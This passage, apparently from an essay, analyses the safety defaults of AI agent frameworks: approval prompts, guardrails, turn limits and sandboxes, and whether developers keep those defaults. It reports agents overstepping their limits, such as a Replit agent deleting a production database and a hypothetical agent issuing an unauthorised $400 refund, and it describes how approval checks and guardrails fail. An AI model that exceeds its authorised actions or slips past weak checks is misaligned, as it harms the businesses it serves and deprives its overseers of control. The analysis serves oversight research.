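4. It repeats this until the model stops asking for tools.

Only the model's own output ends the loop. The cost grows faster than the number of rounds because the model rereads all the earlier text each round. If every round adds the same amount of text, the model reads about 90 times as much in 100 rounds as in 10.

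A maker who cared only about customers' bills would have reason to ship a turn limit, as would one who cared only about preventing repeated refunds. The limits in LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK are therefore useful, but they don't show which motive their makers had. CrewAI's decision to turn delegation off by default is similar, since it both saves model calls and reduces what agents can make one another do.

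A default limit also covers only the loop the framework runs. Bisheng's loop was inside a component that looked like a single model call from outside, so a framework counting turns would not have counted its rounds. Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 repositories with a program that analyses code without running it, and confirmed 68 such failures in 47 projects. That is a small share, but the scan could find only loops visible in the code.

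Defaults show what builders prioritize only when the safer setting has a drawback they would notice. Examples include when guardrails run, whether tool calls need approval, and whether code runs on the host.

### Does the cheaper choice reveal what makers value?

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If someone pays extra for a seat with more legroom, they probably value legroom. The inference is weaker when the chooser may hold unusual beliefs about the options. A passenger who turns down a free life jacket may still value safety but think the jacket has a hole in it.

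Makers of frameworks could hold several beliefs that would lead them to permissive defaults even if they cared a great deal about safety.

The makers of a general-purpose library can't know which tools will be dangerous. In the framework, issue_refund and get_weather are both functions with a name and some arguments. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied decide on permissions by considering the action's scope and risk, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent and where it is running. A library's makers don't have this information when they set a default.

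But not knowing what a tool can do is also a reason for caution. The Claude Agent SDK treats an unfamiliar tool as one that needs approval, and a compulsory setting would require the person who has the missing information to supply it. Lack of knowledge also doesn't explain the defaults for tools that the makers wrote themselves. AG2's makers know what their shell tool can do, and it still runs any command on the host by default.

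Another belief is that responsibility lies with whoever builds the application. Microsoft has put this in its terms, telling customers in an older version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* to "implement meaningful human oversight" as appropriate for the application. A single code now binds all customers of its AI services. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, its internal standard now separates the responsibilities of those who develop a system from those of the people who deploy it.

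This division makes sense because only the shop knows its refund policy. *Guarded Commits* (2026) also notes that many production deployments handle human approval in a system outside the orchestration framework. If a manager already approves every refund in the shop's accounting software, a second request from the framework would only be a nuisance.

However, making developers responsible doesn't settle what the default should be. Developers can take responsibility only for risks they know about, and several of these defaults are hard to discover. The arrangement also benefits the framework's maker, who can offer a simple quickstart and leave oversight to developers.

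A maker may also believe that approval prompts protect very little. Anthropic's experiment, in which professional testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, is a good reason to believe this, but it doesn't justify removing checks altogether. A maker who distrusts prompts and cares about safety should replace them with another check, as Anthropic did in Claude Code by using a second model. In most of the frameworks in the table, approval and automatic checks are both off or missing.

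Together, these beliefs could explain most of the permissive defaults, but they fit two of OpenAI's badly: running input guardrails in parallel in the Agents SDK (as of June 2026) and failing open in the OpenAI Guardrails library (as of February 2026). In both cases the developer has already added a check, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess whether one is wanted, and the default only determines how well the check works. The developer has also accepted responsibility, and no tired employee is involved.

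OpenAI chose to favour speed over safety for some users after someone had described the problem. Speed is still a sensible priority if most guardrails are like the homework check in OpenAI's introductory example. The maintainers may have judged the typical user correctly and accepted a worse result for the shop.

### A careful maker who ships no approval

A builder who cares only about preventing wrongful payments might hesitate to have her framework ask a person before every tool call, because she worries that developers who see approval requests will feel safe and skip the order check.

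Suppose attackers attempt one bad refund at each of 100 shops. Without approval requests, the framework's builder expects 50 shops to write an order check, which would stop every bad refund at those shops. With approval requests on by default, she expects only 30 shops to write the check. Employees at the other 70 would refuse about 10 bad refunds, based on the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment. In total, about 40 bad refunds would be stopped instead of 50, so she ships the framework without approval requests.

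These numbers are invented, apart from the 13.6%, and nobody seems to have measured whether approval requests make developers skip other checks. With these figures, the requests do harm if they cut the number of shops with an order check from 50 to below about 42. But people may catch more. In Yan's experiment, people asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that overreached. At that rate, approval would stop about 60 of the 100 refunds even if no shop wrote a check, and she should turn it on.

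The builder's default therefore matches a careless maker's, although hers depends on which experiment more closely resembles her users, so a critic who looked only at the setting would misjudge her motives.

Two makers could choose the same defaults for different reasons. Suppose both frameworks have no approval step, no automatic checks and a limit of ten turns, so that the refund desk would pay out the same $400 under either. The first maker might want impressive demonstrations and have added the limit because a runaway agent had cost him money. The second might believe that people click through approval requests, that each shop has to write its own checks, and that the limit will contain the damage when a shop gets them wrong.

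Testing could not distinguish these two frameworks, since they contain the same code, but their makers would respond differently to new information. If a study found that people catch most bad refunds when they see only a few requests a day, the second maker would reconsider the default and the first would have no reason to. If a user reported that a check finished too late, the second maker would want to know what the tool had done in the meantime. The changes that makers accepted or refused are therefore better evidence of their motives than the defaults are.

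The two thought experiments show that inferring a maker's values from a cheap default requires other evidence, such as written reasons or a pattern of similar decisions. They do not show that real makers have good motives.

### What defaults do whatever the motive

The shop loses the same amount of money whether its framework's makers were careless or merely mistaken about approval, so the reason for the default matters less to the shop than what the default is and whether anyone changes it.

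The May 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues covers 21 production systems, most of them finished products such as coding assistants, along with a few frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI and Google ADK. They describe four default stances:

- **Open:** the system allows everything until the user restricts it. Aider, a coding tool with no sandbox, is an example.
- **Partial:** common actions go ahead and dangerous ones need permission, as in Claude Code's asking mode.
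- **Tiered:** different layers have different defaults. OpenClaw denies actions at the level of the agent but allows tools inside its sandbox.
- **Closed:** the system denies actions outside a set boundary until the user configures it. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which by default works inside one folder, is an example.

Some of the paper's examples of open defaults don't fit. It lists Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode and Cursor's Auto-Run, but users have to turn both on. It also attributes every public incident it lists to open defaults, including the deletion of a production database by Replit's agent in July 2025. Elsewhere, the paper traces that incident to a sandbox configuration that was too broad, which is a different problem from having no restrictions.

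Fifteen of the 21 systems offer approval while the agent runs, and 16 let someone limit what the agent can reach. Wang and colleagues call such mechanisms the default security architecture of these products. But the 15 include frameworks in which approval stays off until a developer adds it, so the count suggests that makers think approval is worth building, but is weaker evidence that they turn it on.

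The survey's most useful observation is that closed systems often don't stay closed. Users get tired of being blocked, relax the settings and forget that they did. Choosing "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and few of the systems offer a way to narrow it again. By the end of a long session, a strict system can be nearly as open as one that never had restrictions. The survey relies on documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so "often" is a judgement rather than a measured rate. But Anthropic's usage figures for Claude Code support that judgement. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had approved certain shell commands in advance.

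At the refund desk, a closed default would block issue_refund until the developer wrote a rule. If the developer then allowed all refunds, the $400 would go out just as it would under an open default. But a closed default still protects every shop whose developer hasn't yet written the rule. It also leaves a line in the settings that a colleague can find and question, whereas an open default allows refunds without one.

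### Do developers keep the defaults?

Nobody seems to have measured how often developers keep the safety defaults of orchestration frameworks. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) looked at framework adoption across 1,575 repositories, but adoption doesn't show which settings developers leave unchanged. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that most repositories configure their coding tools only with context files, which are written instructions for the model. That suggests people don't explore the settings much, but coding tools are a different kind of software from orchestration frameworks.

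The closest evidence comes from *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026), a study of 433 open-source systems that use LangGraph and run in containers. It found that 58 of them (13.4%) pause for human input. LangGraph doesn't pause unless the developer adds a pause, so the other 375 apparently kept the default.

The figure shows that a pause is unusual in practice, so developers probably don't routinely add one to LangGraph. Some of the 58 may pause only to ask the user a question. But the 375 developers didn't necessarily neglect safety. Many of their systems answer questions or write reports and may have no tool that needs approval, and some may get approval from another system.

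Developers who did add a pause often kept another default that undermines it. Of the 56 pausing systems that the researchers could assess, 23 lose the paused run when the program restarts, as LangGraph's in-memory samples also would. Of the 76 systems with in-memory storage, 16 also had a persistent database running but didn't use it to save their runs. If the refund desk worked this way, a restart over the weekend would erase the request that was waiting for the employee on Monday.

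Mastouri and colleagues also found developers keeping one of Docker's defaults. LangGraph's production server allows up to 180 seconds to finish its work during a shutdown, but Docker by default kills a program after 10. All eight systems whose setting they could check had kept the 10-second limit. When they stopped two of these systems in the middle of a run, Docker killed both before the work was done. The server later resumed each run by repeating the interrupted step, which could pay a customer twice if that step issued a refund. Eight is a small number, and the setting belongs to Docker, but it is a good example of a default that survives because it causes no visible problem until a shutdown interrupts a run.

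Developers seem more willing to change a default when they can see its effects. LangGraph saves nothing by default, so a chatbot built on it forgets its users after every restart, which is easy to notice. Developers had set up storage that survives a restart in 166 of the 265 systems that needed to remember something. A missing approval step is harder to notice, because the refund desk works normally until it mishandles an email.

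There is also evidence that developers add many controls. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. In 148 of them the agent could run commands, and 137 of those had some form of approval or authorization. About 70% had a sandbox or similar isolation.

The 93% and 13.4% figures differ partly because they count different things. Dai and colleagues counted a project if it had any such control anywhere, including a password on part of its programming interface, while the LangGraph figure counts only pauses for a person. Their sample also includes well-known coding tools such as Codex and Gemini CLI, made by large companies with security teams, unlike a refund desk built by a two-person team. Dai and colleagues recorded whether a control existed, not whether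 it worked, and found that projects often protect one route to an action and leave another less clearly protected. Only 8 of the 157 had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

Popular agents usually have some safeguards, but ordinary LangGraph systems rarely pause for human input. Neither study shows how many developers would have been safer with a different default. A better test would compare programs written before and after a maker changed a default, such as when Microsoft made its file tools ask for approval in June 2026, and count how many developers turned the new setting off.

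### Microsoft's policy and Microsoft's default

Some makers have published what they think AI systems should do, so readers can compare their principles with what they ship. Microsoft, for example, released a 37-page draft of a Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. According to WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code's "single overriding objective" is to ensure that people keep meaningful control over AI.

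Microsoft's draft AI code puts its rules ahead of finishing tasks. According to Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'*, a Microsoft model must accept correction and shutdown and must not go beyond what people have authorised. If it can't complete a task without breaking the rules, it should fail the task. Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* (2026) adds that Microsoft would count any violation as a failure, whatever the model achieved by it. Some limits, such as the ban on helping with weapons, would be permanent. Origo's *A Microsoft meghúzta a vörös vonalat* (2026) explains that companies building Microsoft's models into their own services could not switch these limits off.

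In the 2026 Python version of Microsoft Agent Framework, by contrast, developers have to switch on human control for each of their own tools.

Calling this hypocrisy would be unfair. The draft covers models that Microsoft trains itself, while the framework runs models from several companies. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it and was still seeking feedback on its principles. A revised version is due before the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. Restrictions on weapons are also much easier to make universal than restrictions on refunds.

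The draft code and the framework's defaults still don't fit together well. A model that follows the draft perfectly won't work around a refusal, but at the refund desk nothing has been refused. The developer gave the payer issue_refund, the planner asked for $400, and the framework's defaults don't mark that amount as more than anyone authorised. The model could obey every rule about human control and still send the money without a person knowing. According to WAM, Microsoft also wants the code to guide its technical controls, monitoring and model training. If it did the same for its framework, the approval setting would be an obvious place to start.
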